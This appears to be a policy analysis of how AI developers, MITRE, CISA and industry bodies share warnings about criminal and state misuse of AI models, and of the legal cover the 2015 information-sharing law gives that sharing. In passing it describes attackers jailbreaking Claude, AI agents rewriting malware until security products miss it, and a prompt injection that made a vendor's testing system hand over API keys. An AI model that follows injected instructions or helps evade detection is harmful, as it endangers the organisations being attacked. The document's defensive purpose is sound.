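The critics did not all want the same thing. Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, welcomed the disclosure but wanted to see prompts, code samples and examples of where the model had failed or people had stepped in, none of which indicators would have given her. Beaumont's remark that detections already exist supports the case for existing channels. If he is right, defenders need timely warnings about particular attackers more than they need a new vocabulary.

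Google can draw on a different kind of evidence because it owns Mandiant, a company that investigates break-ins for the victims. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), written with Mandiant staff, covers intrusions in which attackers used ARTEX and similar agent frameworks, and advises on defending against them. *Agentic AI frameworks push hacking threat to ‘inflection point,’ Google warns* (Geller, 2026) reports that Google warned in November that such frameworks had brought the hacking threat to an "inflection point". An earlier Google report focused on malware that calls a model while it runs. Evidence from a victim's computers fits the standard formats easily, whereas Anthropic starts with a user's account and often has to work out who the victims are.

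In February 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft jointly described how five state-linked hacking groups had used OpenAI's models. Microsoft proposed nine labels for such behaviour, including "LLM-informed reconnaissance", and said it would work with MITRE to add them to its catalogues. OpenAI used these labels in a threat report that October. Companies had therefore noticed the gap in the vocabulary more than two years before Anthropic published its study.

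The companies also use different names for attackers. Anthropic numbers its "generative threat groups" (GTGs), Microsoft names groups after weather, and Google gives many of the best-known ones an APT number (for "advanced persistent threat"). The group that Microsoft calls Midnight Blizzard is APT29 in ATT&CK, and Anthropic thinks its GTG-20006 is probably connected with it. STIX has a field for aliases, but somebody must first establish that two names refer to the same people.

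A developer may have unusual evidence about who is misusing its model. GTG-1002's operators generally worked from nine to six, took weekends off and apparently stopped for a Chinese holiday. This pattern is weak evidence on its own, but another company that had seen the same hours and targets could combine its records with the developer's.

Public reports come too late to be a good source of indicators. Anthropic detected GTG-1002 in mid-September 2025 and disclosed it publicly about two months later. OpenAI also publishes its cases in periodic reports. An attacker can replace a server in much less time, so readers gain more from the account of the attacker's methods. The private exchanges that Klein mentioned may have been much faster, but Anthropic has not given their dates.

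### The cases of September 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, answers some of the criticism. The company published indicators for five of the six groups in its main cyber cases, including server addresses, domains and the identifiers of Telegram groups. It also named the malware one group used. It published no indicators for the sixth group, GTG-10007, but described that group's methods in detail.

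Easterly would also learn more from Anthropic's account, which describes the attackers' automated workflows step by step and the decisions people still made, mainly choosing targets and reviewing what they had stolen. It includes much less about how often the agents failed, so outsiders still can't tell how reliable the attackers' methods were.

Standard records suit some of these cases better than others. GTG-20006, a group Anthropic links to Russian espionage, used AI agents to check whether security products could detect its malware and, if so, to rebuild it until they couldn't. A shared file hash would soon be useless against such a group.

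Other parts of the operation were harder to change. The group broke into companies that run hotel Wi-Fi and redirected guests to servers that delivered malware. It also abused a legitimate method of signing in to Microsoft 365. Defenders can describe both methods in ordinary terms. Microsoft had evidence of the hotel attacks without Anthropic's account records, and described them publicly in July, two months before Anthropic's report. Anthropic could see how the group planned and automated its work.

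Stolen access causes a different problem, because the account details identify the victim rather than the attacker. Criminals associated with the ShinyHunters group stole API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use an AI model, from companies they had broken into. They used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A French-speaking hacktivist, GTG-50029, ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys and mixed his requests with those of the real owners. If a developer shared the account holder's name and payment details as signs of an attacker, other companies might ban the victim. A sender can mark an indicator in STIX as "compromised" rather than malicious, but only if it knows about the theft.

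GTG-10007 was a group of Chinese-speaking operators, at least two of them undergraduates, who had AI agents look for unknown flaws in security products and network equipment. One workflow found more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. ATT&CK has a technique number for developing exploits, but it doesn't identify the product or the flaw, which the manufacturer needs to know. An ordinary vulnerability report, which is also an existing format, would serve better in this case.

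Anthropic says that the attacks were familiar and that none depended on an entirely new technique. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* summed this up as "Cheaper attacks, not new ones". The hacktivist did exploit an undocumented flaw in WordPress, the website software, but attackers were exploiting unknown flaws long before they had AI models. The cyber cases therefore support the view that existing formats can carry most of the information, though they give little idea of how cheap an attack has become.

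The report also covers six other kinds of harm, from fraud to biological misuse, which the 832-account study did not include. In one influence operation, a French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites. The sites' domains would fit into a STIX file. But the important question was whether real people had read the articles, which ATT&CK wasn't designed to answer, so Anthropic assessed the operation's effect with the Breakout Scale, a six-step measure of how far content has spread.

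### Changing the catalogues

Anthropic wants MITRE to extend ATT&CK. In June, Guru and colleagues said the company was in talks with MITRE about new categories that would cut across the existing tactics and describe how an agent links techniques together. Their examples were orchestrating a whole attack and choosing targets autonomously.

MITRE has been adding AI to the catalogue, mostly one technique at a time. Version 19, released on 28 April 2026, has entries for obtaining AI tools, querying public AI services, and generating content such as phishing messages. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense keeps generating content separate from writing malicious code. MITRE's record of GTG-1002 uses the entries for obtaining AI and generating content. These show that the group had a model and used it to write documents, but not that the model ran most of the attack.

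The April release also shows why a shared vocabulary takes work to keep up to date. According to MITRE ATT&CK's *Updates* (2026), MITRE split the Defense Evasion tactic into two, one for hiding from security tools and one for disabling them. Guru and colleagues had found Defense Evasion in 84% of their accounts, more than any other tactic. Analysts comparing that study with newer records must now convert the old labels.

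MITRE released version 20 of ATT&CK on 13 October. MITRE ATT&CK's *Updates* (2026) mentions new techniques that target or use AI, and a record of an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems. Rees, in *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix*, counts nine additions to the main catalogue, including direct and indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker gives an AI system harmful instructions or hides them in material it will read. Prompt injection would cover another case from September, in which GTG-50020 planted instructions in an AI vendor's testing system and got it to hand over API keys.

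However, these entries each describe a single step. MITRE kept the fifteen tactics it had in April, and its summary of the October changes doesn't mention a category for orchestration.

MITRE could reasonably argue for leaving orchestration out. ATT&CK catalogues what attackers do, and it has never had an entry for how a human team divides its work, even though a well-organised ransomware gang is more dangerous than a disorganised one. An entry is also most useful when defenders can observe the behaviour. A victim may see a rapid series of logins, but usually can't tell whether a person or a model chose them.

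This second difficulty may be shrinking. *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026), by two researchers at Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tracks campaigns in which attackers used autonomous agents to break into several kinds of system. The agents used standard tools but left distinctive traces. If other defenders can recognise the same traces, MITRE could describe them and security vendors could share them, even when the attacker runs an open model that no developer can monitor.

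MITRE also has a catalogue for AI, called ATLAS. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense describes it as a collection of methods for attacking and defending AI-enabled systems. One entry, which appears in MITRE D3FEND's *AI Agent*, covers an intruder who takes over an AI agent on the victim's computer and sends commands through it. GTG-1002 instead used its own agent to attack other people's computers.

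But GTG-1002 also tricked Claude, and MITRE ATLAS has an entry for jailbreaks. A developer could use ATLAS to label how the group got Claude to cooperate and ATT&CK to label what it then did to its victims. The two catalogues are already partly linked, since ATLAS connects its reconnaissance tactic to the equivalent in ATT&CK. Neither has an obvious label for a customer who asks the model for help with a crime without tricking it, and the Frontier Model Forum's agreement has the same gap.

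New catalogue entries take time. MITRE's record of GTG-1002 uses version 19, which came out more than five months after Anthropic's announcement. Mike Cunningham, a programme manager at MITRE, says that recent work on ATLAS included faster reporting of new threats (Cunningham, 2026). A developer can send a warning before a catalogue number exists by describing the new behaviour in free text, then add the number later.

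MITRE already has a channel that could collect such descriptions. In October 2024 it launched AI Incident Sharing, where organisations submit incidents involving AI systems and can learn from anonymised accounts of others' incidents. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense listed the work as ongoing in 2025. MITRE set up the channel mainly for organisations whose own AI systems had been attacked or had failed, and there is little public information about whether AI developers use it to report misuse by their users.

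For banks, hospitals and other defenders, modest changes would probably be enough. Developers could agree on a few extra fields, such as which steps a model carried out, how fast it worked and which decisions people made. The current version of STIX allows extensions, so developers could use these fields before OASIS added them to the standard. Recipients' software would also have to read the fields, which is a good reason to design them with defenders. MITRE says its ATT&CK advisers already include staff from defenders such as JPMorgan Chase, HCA Healthcare and CISA.

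Extra fields would be less useful to developers who want to compare suspicious users. They need example conversations and patterns of requests, which vary from case to case and may contain a working jailbreak. A standard cover sheet might help them sort cases, but an investigator would still have to read the evidence.

### How to test the formats

A developer could test how much the catalogues miss by randomly sampling the accounts it has banned, including those it found hard to describe. Outside analysts could then try to write up each case using ATT&CK, ATLAS and STIX, and report the share of important behaviour they could not label. That share would be more informative than Anthropic's finding that everything fitted, because a random sample would not favour cases that are easy to map.

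An experiment could also show whether the missing information changes what people do. Security teams at several banks could search their systems for the same simulated attack, half with a standard record and half with the developer's full account. If both groups found the intruder equally quickly and raised about as many false alarms, there would be no reason to build a new format for defenders. Investigators at a second AI developer could run a similar test on simulated accounts. The full account would probably help them more, since a request that looks harmless in one conversation may look suspicious once they know how the attacker divided up the work.

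Anthropic sent indicators from the GTG-1002 case to other organisations in 2025, and those organisations presumably know whether the indicators helped them find anything. If Anthropic and the recipients published the number of intrusions found, accounts closed and false alarms raised, outsiders could judge whether a standard record of AI misuse had helped anyone catch an attacker.

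## Whether warnings reach those who can act in time

Even a well-formatted warning fails if it arrives after the attacker has taken the data, or goes to people who can't act on it. Existing channels are worth extending only if they work, and a new one is worth building only if it would be faster or reach people they miss. Auditors and academics have measured parts of the existing system, but AI developers have published much less about how quickly their own warnings reach recipients.

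### Automated Indicator Sharing since 2017

Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), CISA's free programme for sending indicators from machine to machine, has the longest public record. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general criticised it in 2024, and The Record reported the main findings: participation had fallen from 304 organisations in 2020 to 135 in 2022, the number of indicators had dropped by 93%, and CISA had no strategy for recruiting organisations that could supply data. The inspector general's follow-up audit, *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), extends the figures to 2024.

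| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

The recovery in 2024 came almost entirely from one company, a security platform that joined that March. It supplied 89% of the indicators in the collection open to all participants and 83% of those in the collection for federal agencies. Each share comes to about 4.4 million, so the 2024 total probably counts the same indicators twice. Without that company, the total would have been about 1.5 million. The collapse in 2022 happened mainly because one federal participant, which had supplied about nine million indicators, stopped sharing them.

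The number of participants understates the programme's reach, because some are ISACs that can pass the data to their own members. The auditors checked 34 unclassified indicators and found that CISA had shared them promptly. IC OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025), which combines reviews by several inspectors general, concludes that sharing improved in 2023 and 2024. But these reviews mainly tested whether agencies passed information on, and they provide little evidence of how often recipients used it to stop an attack. Only ten of the 135 participants the auditors asked about AIS replied, and those ten found it useful.

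Recipients told CISA that they could cope with the volume but struggled to pick out what mattered to their sector. CISA has acknowledged that practitioners want context and precision as well as speed. That should suit AI developers, who are more likely to have a detailed account of one attacker than a list of a million addresses. It also means connecting a developer to AIS would achieve little by itself.

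CISA's experience with classified indicators is a warning for supporters of a fusion center. In 2023 it shared 2,315 classified indicators and defensive measures with a few infrastructure companies. It then stopped, because officials judged that the technology and staff cost more than the results justified. The comparison is loose, since Hersman wants cleared experts to discuss particular attackers rather than run a classified feed. According to the audit, the department also had 1,991 active private-sector clearances in 2024, so clearing a few dozen AI investigators for her plan looks feasible.

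### How much commercial feeds miss

Companies that can afford it buy threat information from security vendors, but these paid feeds may not do better than a free government programme. *A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman and colleagues, 2020) compared the indicators of two leading vendors and found almost no overlap, either with each other or with four large open feeds. Even for the 22 attackers that both vendors claimed to track, the average overlap was only 2.5% to 4.0%. The few indicators that appeared in both paid feeds reached the second about a month after the first, on average.

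The low overlap suggests that each vendor sees a small part of what attackers use, perhaps because the vendors have different customers. If so, an AI developer's indicators would probably be new to most defenders, though defenders would still miss a great deal even with the extra feed. The month's delay is weaker evidence about sharing, because it concerns competitors who had no arrangement to tell each other. An ISAC that forwarded a warning the same week would be much faster.

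*Reading the Tea leaves* (Li, Dunn and colleagues, 2019) compared a wide range of public and commercial threat feeds and found serious limitations in using them for their stated purpose. Customers still pay for feeds, and in 14 interviews Bouwman and colleagues found that buyers worried less about coverage than about saving their analysts' time, and mostly judged feeds informally. Buyers might therefore welcome a short, relevant warning from an AI developer, but their informal judgements won't show whether it prevented anything.

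The best evidence for a specialised channel comes from the pandemic, when volunteers formed the COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition to collect and publish malicious domains. Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues found in *Helping hands* that existing abuse-detection services had already detected 58.4% of all the domains on the coalition's list when it added them, but only 25.1% of those related to COVID-19. A group that concentrated on one new subject had found domains that the general services had missed, although some of these may have been harmless.

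A channel for AI misuse might do the same, but leads would be harder to find. People looking for pandemic scams could search new domain names for words like "covid". An attack planned with a model usually has no similar sign to search for, so AI developers would have to supply most of the leads.

### Why companies take information and give none

Suppose a company spends $2,000 of staff time cleaning and sending a warning that saves each of fifty other members $500. The other members save $25,000 in total, but the sender gets none of it. Each member would do best by receiving the others' warnings and sending none, which economists call free riding. If every member did this, there would be no warnings to receive. Companies have even less reason to send warnings when the savings may go to a rival or when they fear a lawsuit.

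AIS seems to have this problem, since it is voluntary and free, and one company supplies most of its data. Selfishness explains only part of it, though. CISA officials told DHS OIG that some agencies didn't want to spend resources preparing information for outsiders, while others believed they had nothing unique to offer. Organisations do harm when they keep valuable information to themselves, and AI developers could easily be among them. A water utility that only receives warnings does no harm, because the channel exists to protect it.

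A small group of developers can deal with free riding fairly well, because members can withhold information from any member that shares none. A utility can't bargain this way because it has little that a developer needs, so whether it gets a warning depends on the developer's sense of responsibility, concern for its reputation, or legal duty. This favours a developers' channel for account signals, and it means a channel to victims could be open for years but carry few warnings.

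### CISA and the Multi-State ISAC after the cuts

Some channels that developers might use have shrunk. *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* (Greig, 2026) reported in August that nearly 1,000 people, almost a third of CISA's workforce, had left since President Trump returned to office. Industry leaders and local officials had told a senator that the agency had become less responsive. The president's budget for 2027 proposed eliminating nearly 900 more positions.

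At the same time, CISA was preparing to hire about 250 people to rebuild its core teams, Geller (2026) reported in September in *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*. That would replace roughly a quarter of those who had left, though new staff would need time to win the trust of companies that knew their predecessors. *Who's Going to Protect America's Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?* (McKay, 2026) reported that by November CISA had scaled back its help to infrastructure operators and still had no confirmed director. Democratic members of Congress have asked the Government Accountability Office to study the effects of the cuts, which nobody outside the agency can currently measure.

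The Multi-State ISAC has lost more of its reach. Federal funding, which it had received since 2005, let it offer free membership to state and local governments. Route Fifty's *‘It’s not over’* (2026) reports that in 2025 CISA ended a $10 million partnership with the ISAC's operator, the Center for Internet Security (CIS). CIS paid for the affected services itself for some months, then began charging members because the remaining federal funding was due to end on 30 September, according to its *MS-ISAC Membership FAQ*.

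The MS-ISAC's membership fell by more than half. Cybersecurity Dive's *MS-ISAC enters uncertain new era after losing federal funding* lists 21 states, two territories and about 2,700 local bodies, such as cities, school districts, hospitals and police departments, as members in mid-June 2026. Some cities and counties had left because they couldn't afford the fees. The ISAC still reaches thousands of organisations, but those it lost are probably among the least able to buy protection elsewhere, and Meserole expects AI-enabled attacks to affect small operators most.

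Large companies have more options. In February 2026, JPMorgan Chase, Mastercard, AT&T, Berkshire Hathaway Energy and others launched the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure. Geller (2026), in *New cybersecurity industry coalition aims to lead US critical infrastructure protection*, described operators losing faith in the government's ability and willingness to help.

These losses weaken the argument that existing channels already reach the victims, but a new institution wouldn't necessarily reach them better, since it would have to recruit the same small utilities. Paying the fees of the local governments that left the Multi-State ISAC would be a more direct way to restore its reach.

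### From detection to publication

The attackers in Anthropic's reports often need only hours. In one of GTG-1002's intrusions, Claude took two to six hours to copy and sort a database, and a person then reviewed the results in five to twenty minutes. Criminals linked to ShinyHunters went from one stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In another operation, they stole more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours.

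Anthropic has published some of the dates needed to compare its response with these speeds.

| Stage | GTG-1002 | ShinyHunters affiliates |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic detects the activity | Mid-September 2025 | No date given |
| Anthropic bans the accounts | Over the next ten days | No date given |
| Anthropic informs other companies | No date given | No date given |
| Anthropic informs victims | During the same ten days, "as appropriate" | No date given |
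| Anthropic publishes the case | November 2025 | September 2026 |

Anthropic investigated for ten days, closing accounts as it found them. That is quick for an investigation of about thirty targets, but it was long enough for the group to steal many databases. Investigators face a difficult choice, because closing the first account at once may alert the attackers before investigators have found the rest. Warning the likely victims early, even while some accounts stay open, would reduce the harm from waiting.

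Defenders who rely on public reports wait much longer. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, so the delay from disruption to publication ranged from a few weeks to about nine months. The slowest case may have been the French advertising agency's network of fake news sites. Anthropic dates one sign of coordination to 11 September 2025, when the sites published nearly identical articles within three minutes. It disrupted the network in December 2025 at the earliest and described it publicly about a year after the articles appeared.

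Slow detection can matter more than slow sharing. The ShinyHunters affiliates and the French-speaking hacktivist each used stolen API keys for weeks. A faster channel would have cut that time only if somebody had noticed the theft. The most useful warning might then have gone from the victim to the AI developer, since a company that finds a break-in can ask the developer to cancel its keys the same day.

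Warnings can also come from outside both groups. The research project All Eyes on Wagner tipped off Anthropic about a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic, and Anthropic then found and removed the account. The researchers could do this without belonging to a closed forum, as long as someone at the company would read their evidence.

A fast channel would have helped most against GTG-50020, the criminal group that stole API keys from an AI vendor's testing system. The keys belonged to accounts with several AI providers, and any of those providers could have cancelled its own keys within minutes of hearing about the theft. The group then used similar methods to attack about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. If it worked at a steady pace, a warning at the end of the first day would have reached more than twenty companies before the group attacked them. Most of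 the thirty must have been outside the Frontier Model Forum, which has only six members.

### How victims find out

In its six main cyber cases of September 2026, Anthropic mentions contacting victims only in the ShinyHunters case, although it shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate" in all six. It may have told other victims, directly or through those partners. Anthropic does not state in either report how many organisations it contacted, how it reached them, or whether any received the warning before losing data.

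Many of the victims were outside the United States. GTG-20006 concentrated on Ukraine and Europe, the hacktivist attacked European political parties and media, and GTG-10007 carried out its hands-on intrusions only against organisations in China. CISA and the American ISACs are poorly placed to warn most of these victims. National response teams already pass warnings across borders, which is a point in favour of existing channels. But an American developer may be reluctant to send evidence to a Chinese agency, even when the victim is Chinese.

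A late warning can still be valuable. The hacktivist hid a backdoor among a website's font files and tampered with one victim's backups so that restoring them would reinfect the site. The victim's own staff might have missed either one, but Anthropic had seen the attacker's work and could tell them where to look, even months after the break-in. An ordinary list of server addresses would not help them clean up.

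The US government has a programme that does almost exactly what an AI developer would need if it knew whom an attacker was targeting. Under CISA's Pre-Ransomware Notification Initiative, researchers report signs that a ransomware gang is inside a network, and CISA warns the organisation before the gang encrypts or steals its data. CISA counted more than 3,300 warnings after the programme's launch in March 2023, over 2,100 of them in 2024. In *CISA's Pre-Ransomware Notification and You*, DeGrazia gives a later total of more than 4,300 and an estimate that the warnings may have prevented $9 billion in damage.

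That works out at about $2.1 million per warning. The estimate is rough because it depends on how many gangs would have gone through with their attacks and how many organisations acted in time. The number of warnings is more certain, and it shows that an existing agency can contact thousands of victims individually. A developer that saw a user preparing ransomware against a named hospital could send a warning through the same agency without waiting for a new institution.

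But the programme depended heavily on David Stern, who led it. He resigned on 19 December 2025 after the department ordered him to take a job with its emergency-management agency in Boston or leave, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Developers would be wise to have more than one contact for sharing warnings.

### An attacker who moves to another developer

Banning an attacker protects the developer's own service, but the attacker can open an account elsewhere. OpenAI warned in April that some attackers already use several services, and Anthropic's cases include a Bangladeshi propagandist who rotated through 29 Claude accounts. Public reports cover attackers who use several services at once more than those who move after a ban, so it is unclear how common such moves are.

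These invented numbers illustrate what sharing could achieve. An attacker uses three developers' models in turn, and each developer takes ten days to detect him on its own. After each ban, he takes one day to open an account with the next developer. With sharing, the first developer's signal reaches the others two days after its ban, and each takes one day to check a match before closing the account.

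| Days at work with | No sharing | Signal shared and recognised | Signal recognised half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First developer | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Second developer | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| Third developer | 10 | 1 | 5.5 |
| Total | 30 | 13 | 21.5 |

The signal cuts his total time by more than half if the other developers recognise him. If he changes his payment card and phone number often enough to avoid a match in half of cases, the average reduction is half as large. A public report two months later would not reduce his time at all, because he would have finished with all three developers by the thirty-second day.

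Sharing doesn't affect the first ten days in this example, and the attacker could still steal a database in just two days on the second developer's service. Sharing account signals therefore shortens a campaign but can't replace warnings to its targets. It helps more against someone who uses all three services at once, because the first developer to catch him can alert the other two.

### The cost of sharing the wrong accounts

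The illustration assumes that the first developer has banned the right person. Serious attackers are so rare among users that even an accurate detector will mostly flag innocent people. If *p* is the proportion of accounts that belong to attackers, *s* the proportion of attackers the detector flags, and *f* the proportion of other users it flags by mistake, then the proportion of flagged accounts that really belong to attackers is

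*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Suppose a hypothetical service has 100 million accounts, of which 1,000 belong to serious attackers. Its detector flags 90% of the attackers and 0.1% of everyone else. It therefore flags 900 attackers and about 100,000 innocent users, so fewer than 1% of the flagged accounts belong to attackers. A developer that automatically shared these flags with its competitors would be sending them a list of mostly innocent customers.

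The quality of the review matters far more than the speed of the channel. Suppose investigators review every flag, confirm 90% of the attackers and clear 99% of the innocent users. They are left with 810 attackers and about 1,000 innocent users, so fewer than half of the accounts they share belong to attackers. If they clear 99.9% of the innocent users instead, about 100 remain, and roughly 89% of the shared accounts belong to attackers.

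The harm also depends on how recipients respond. If each of the 1,000 innocent people has one account with another developer, and that developer bans every match, sharing doubles the number of wrongful bans. If the second developer investigates first and is equally good at clearing the innocent, only about ten people lose a second account. This is why Lantern's rule is that a match justifies only an investigation.

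The second review would catch fewer mistakes than that, because the two developers' errors are related. A professional who tests clients' defences looks suspicious to both for the same reasons. The recipient may also trust the first developer's judgement too much. Testers could then lose access to several companies' models at once, which would harm the defenders the channel is supposed to help.

Some information carries little of this risk. A developer can share a stolen API key, a malware sample or the address of a server that controls malware without accusing a customer, and the recipient can often check this information directly. Developers could send it within hours and hold back names and payment details until a person has reviewed the case.

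### Models that nobody monitors

These calculations don't apply if the attacker runs a private copy of an openly released model, because he has no account to ban. A company that rents him the hardware may have his payment details but usually can't see what he asks the model. Bans and shared signals may even encourage attackers to switch to such models.

Driving an attacker off commercial services hinders him less if an open model can do his task nearly as well. OpenAI expects open-source models to keep improving and advanced cyber abilities to become available worldwide. Free public agent frameworks such as PentAGI already provide much of the structure that GTG-1002 had to build for itself, and Anthropic found that GTG-50020 and the hacktivist used such frameworks.

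A developer's channel can do little about such an attacker, and neither could a government body that relied on developers' records. Evidence has to come from victims, security vendors or intelligence agencies, who then share it through channels that defenders already use. In August 2026, for example, federal agencies warned of an "active threat" to infrastructure from attackers who used AI-generated scripts to exploit weaknesses.

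This is a strong reason to maintain the existing channels, whatever else governments or companies build, but a weaker reason to neglect the developers' channel, because many attackers still use commercial models and some leave good evidence when they do.

### Figures that developers and agencies could collect

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum could find out how often attackers move between them. Each would convert the payment details of accounts it had banned for serious misuse over the past year into scrambled codes. The members would then count how many codes matched an account with another member, and measure how long each matching account stayed active after the first ban. If very few matched, sharing account details would gain little and probably not justify the risk to innocent users. If many matching accounts stayed active for weeks, the case for a quick exchange would be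 strong, though the count would miss anyone who had changed cards.

For each case, a developer could also record when it first suspected an attack, when it identified the target and when the target received a warning. It could publish the typical delays and the share of victims warned before they lost data without revealing anything useful to attackers. It should also count the accounts it closed because of another company's signal and later restored.

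CISA and several ISACs could test existing channels by sending a harmless practice warning that asks members to block a test address, then measuring how many do so within an hour, a day and a week. They could include local governments that have left the Multi-State ISAC, to see whether the warning reaches them by another route. If most small utilities blocked the address within a day, developers could send their warnings through the same channels. If the utilities received the warning but none acted, they would need staff or automatic blocking, which a new channel would not provide. A new channel to defenders would make sense only if the warning did not reach them and the existing bodies could not fix that with more money and members.

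## Whether the law permits and protects the sharing

Before a developer warns anyone about misuse, its lawyers will consider the risks to the company. A user might sue over a breach of privacy, and a regulator might treat an exchange between competitors as collusion. A journalist might obtain information the company gave to a government agency, or the agency might use it against the company. In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 addresses all of these risks, but only for information that fits its definitions, which Congress wrote years before anyone sold access to a frontier model.

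### What the 2015 Act protects

The main definitions are in the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*. It defines a "cybersecurity threat" as an action on or through an information system that may result in an unauthorised effort to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of a system or the information in it. Congress excluded actions protected by the First Amendment and conduct that only breaks a consumer agreement, such as a website's terms of service.

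A "cyber threat indicator" is information necessary to describe or identify certain features of an attack. These features include malicious reconnaissance, a security vulnerability, a method of defeating a security control, the attacker's command of infected machines, and the harm an incident caused or could cause. A catch-all covers any other attribute of a cybersecurity threat, as long as no other law forbids disclosing it. The legal term therefore includes many attack techniques and is much broader than the server addresses and file hashes that security teams call indicators. The Act also covers "defensive measures", such as a firewall rule or a program that spots malicious traffic.

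A company may share either kind of information for a "cybersecurity purpose", which means protecting an information system, or the information in it, from a threat or vulnerability. The U.S. Code allows this "notwithstanding any other provision of law", so the Act overrides federal and state privacy laws that would otherwise forbid the sharing. Courts must promptly dismiss lawsuits against private companies over sharing that follows the Act's rules. Antitrust law does not apply to the exchange. Government officials who receive the information must withhold it from public records requests and may not use it to regulate the company's lawful activities.

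In return, the company must protect the information against unauthorised access and check it for personal details before sending it. It must remove anything that it knows identifies a specific person and is not directly related to the threat. DHS and DOJ's *Guidance to Assist Non-Federal Entities to Share Cyber Threat Indicators* (2024) gives the example of a phishing email. The company can usually share the sender's address, the malicious link and the text of the message, but should usually remove the recipients' names. If an attacker sends phishing emails from an employee's hijacked account at a large company, the company may share the exact address because others can't block the emails without it. A company that knowingly leaves in irrelevant personal details loses the Act's protection.

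These rules do not favour an ISAC over the Frontier Model Forum, because protection for sharing between private companies depends on what is shared and why. A developer that sends a qualifying indicator to an ISAC keeps its legal protection even if the ISAC later mishandles the indicator. Recipients must obey lawful restrictions that the sender places on an indicator, which may make a Traffic Light label more binding than it is on its own.

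The channel matters more when the recipient is the federal government. To be protected from liability, a company must generally submit information through the Department of Homeland Security's automated system, web form or email address. Exceptions cover a company's communications with its own regulator and follow-up conversations about an indicator it has already submitted. A developer that sent a new indicator directly to CAISI or the NSA would keep the antitrust exemption and the protection from public disclosure, but not the protection from liability. DHS and DOJ note that reporting a crime to the police generally raises no liability issue.

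Under the U.S. Code, the president can designate a second agency to receive indicators with the same protection, after giving Congress 30 days' notice. The candidates include the Commerce Department, where CAISI sits, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, but the president may not choose the Defense Department or the NSA. A government-led fusion center could therefore get liability protection for cyber information without a new law, as long as the NSA's staff did not run the intake.

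The Act is less helpful for warning victims abroad. It covers sharing between "non-Federal entities", and the U.S. Code excludes foreign governments from that term. An American developer would be covered if it warned a Ukrainian bank but, on a plain reading, not if it sent the same warning to Ukraine's national response team. The developer could instead send the warning to CISA and ask the agency to pass it on.

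### Expiry and short extensions

The Act's ten-year term expired at the end of September 2025. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Congress has since revived it only through temporary funding bills. The latest extension became law on 2 September 2026, and the Act will expire again on 11 December unless Congress renews it (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). On 8 December, House members introduced a bill that would fund the government until 19 March 2027 and extend the Act again (Matishak, 2026, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*).

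Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) counts two lapses, while Matishak counts "a handful". A lapse does not remove protection for information companies had already shared, but new sharing has to rely on other laws. A Senate bill sponsored by Gary Peters would have retroactively protected sharing during the first lapse, which suggests he thought companies were exposed.

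Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend the Act to 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible, has refused to allow a long extension without an amendment to stop officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Democrats take over the Senate next year, and Matishak expects Maggie Hassan, who co-sponsored a ten-year extension, to lead the committee.

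The uncertainty has probably deterred newcomers more than it has stopped companies that already share. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, told Roll Call he had not seen "too much change" in sharing, but that the Act's uncertain status may have discouraged organisations from starting or expanding. Most AI developers are still starting or expanding their sharing. The Frontier Model Forum's members signed their agreement only six months before the first lapse, and any company that joins them now must ask its lawyers to approve sharing that could lose its legal protection within days.

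The administration's planned AI-ISAC, a new federal body for cyber threats, would have the same problem. CNAS (2026) pointed out in March that this plan and the plan to share AI vulnerabilities through existing mechanisms both depend on the voluntary cooperation that the Act makes possible. If Congress let the Act lapse, the AI-ISAC's members would be no better protected than members of the banks' ISAC.

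### Four items from a developer's files

If a developer wanted to share an internet address, a jailbreak, a user's conversations about writing malware, and another user's questions about a pathogen, the Act would treat the four very differently.

| Item | Protection under the 2015 Act | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Internet address used by a banned account | Clear, if the user was attacking computer systems | An address can identify reconnaissance or an attack |
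| Jailbreak | Arguable | A model's safeguard may or may not be a "security control" |
| Conversations about writing malware | Arguable for the full text, clear for malware taken from it | Much of the text may not be necessary to describe the threat |
| Questions about a pathogen | Absent | The danger is to people rather than information systems |

These answers interpret the definitions and are not settled law. The DHS and DOJ guidance has no legal force, and CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook Fact Sheet* (2025) states only that the Act covers AI information "to the extent" that it qualifies as an indicator or defensive measure.

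The address is the easiest case because the guidance gives several close examples. A company may share an address that someone appears to be using to test its website for an unpatched flaw, or the addresses of servers that control infected machines. If GTG-1002's operators had logged in to Claude from a particular server while their agents broke into networks, Anthropic could have shared that server's address with confidence.

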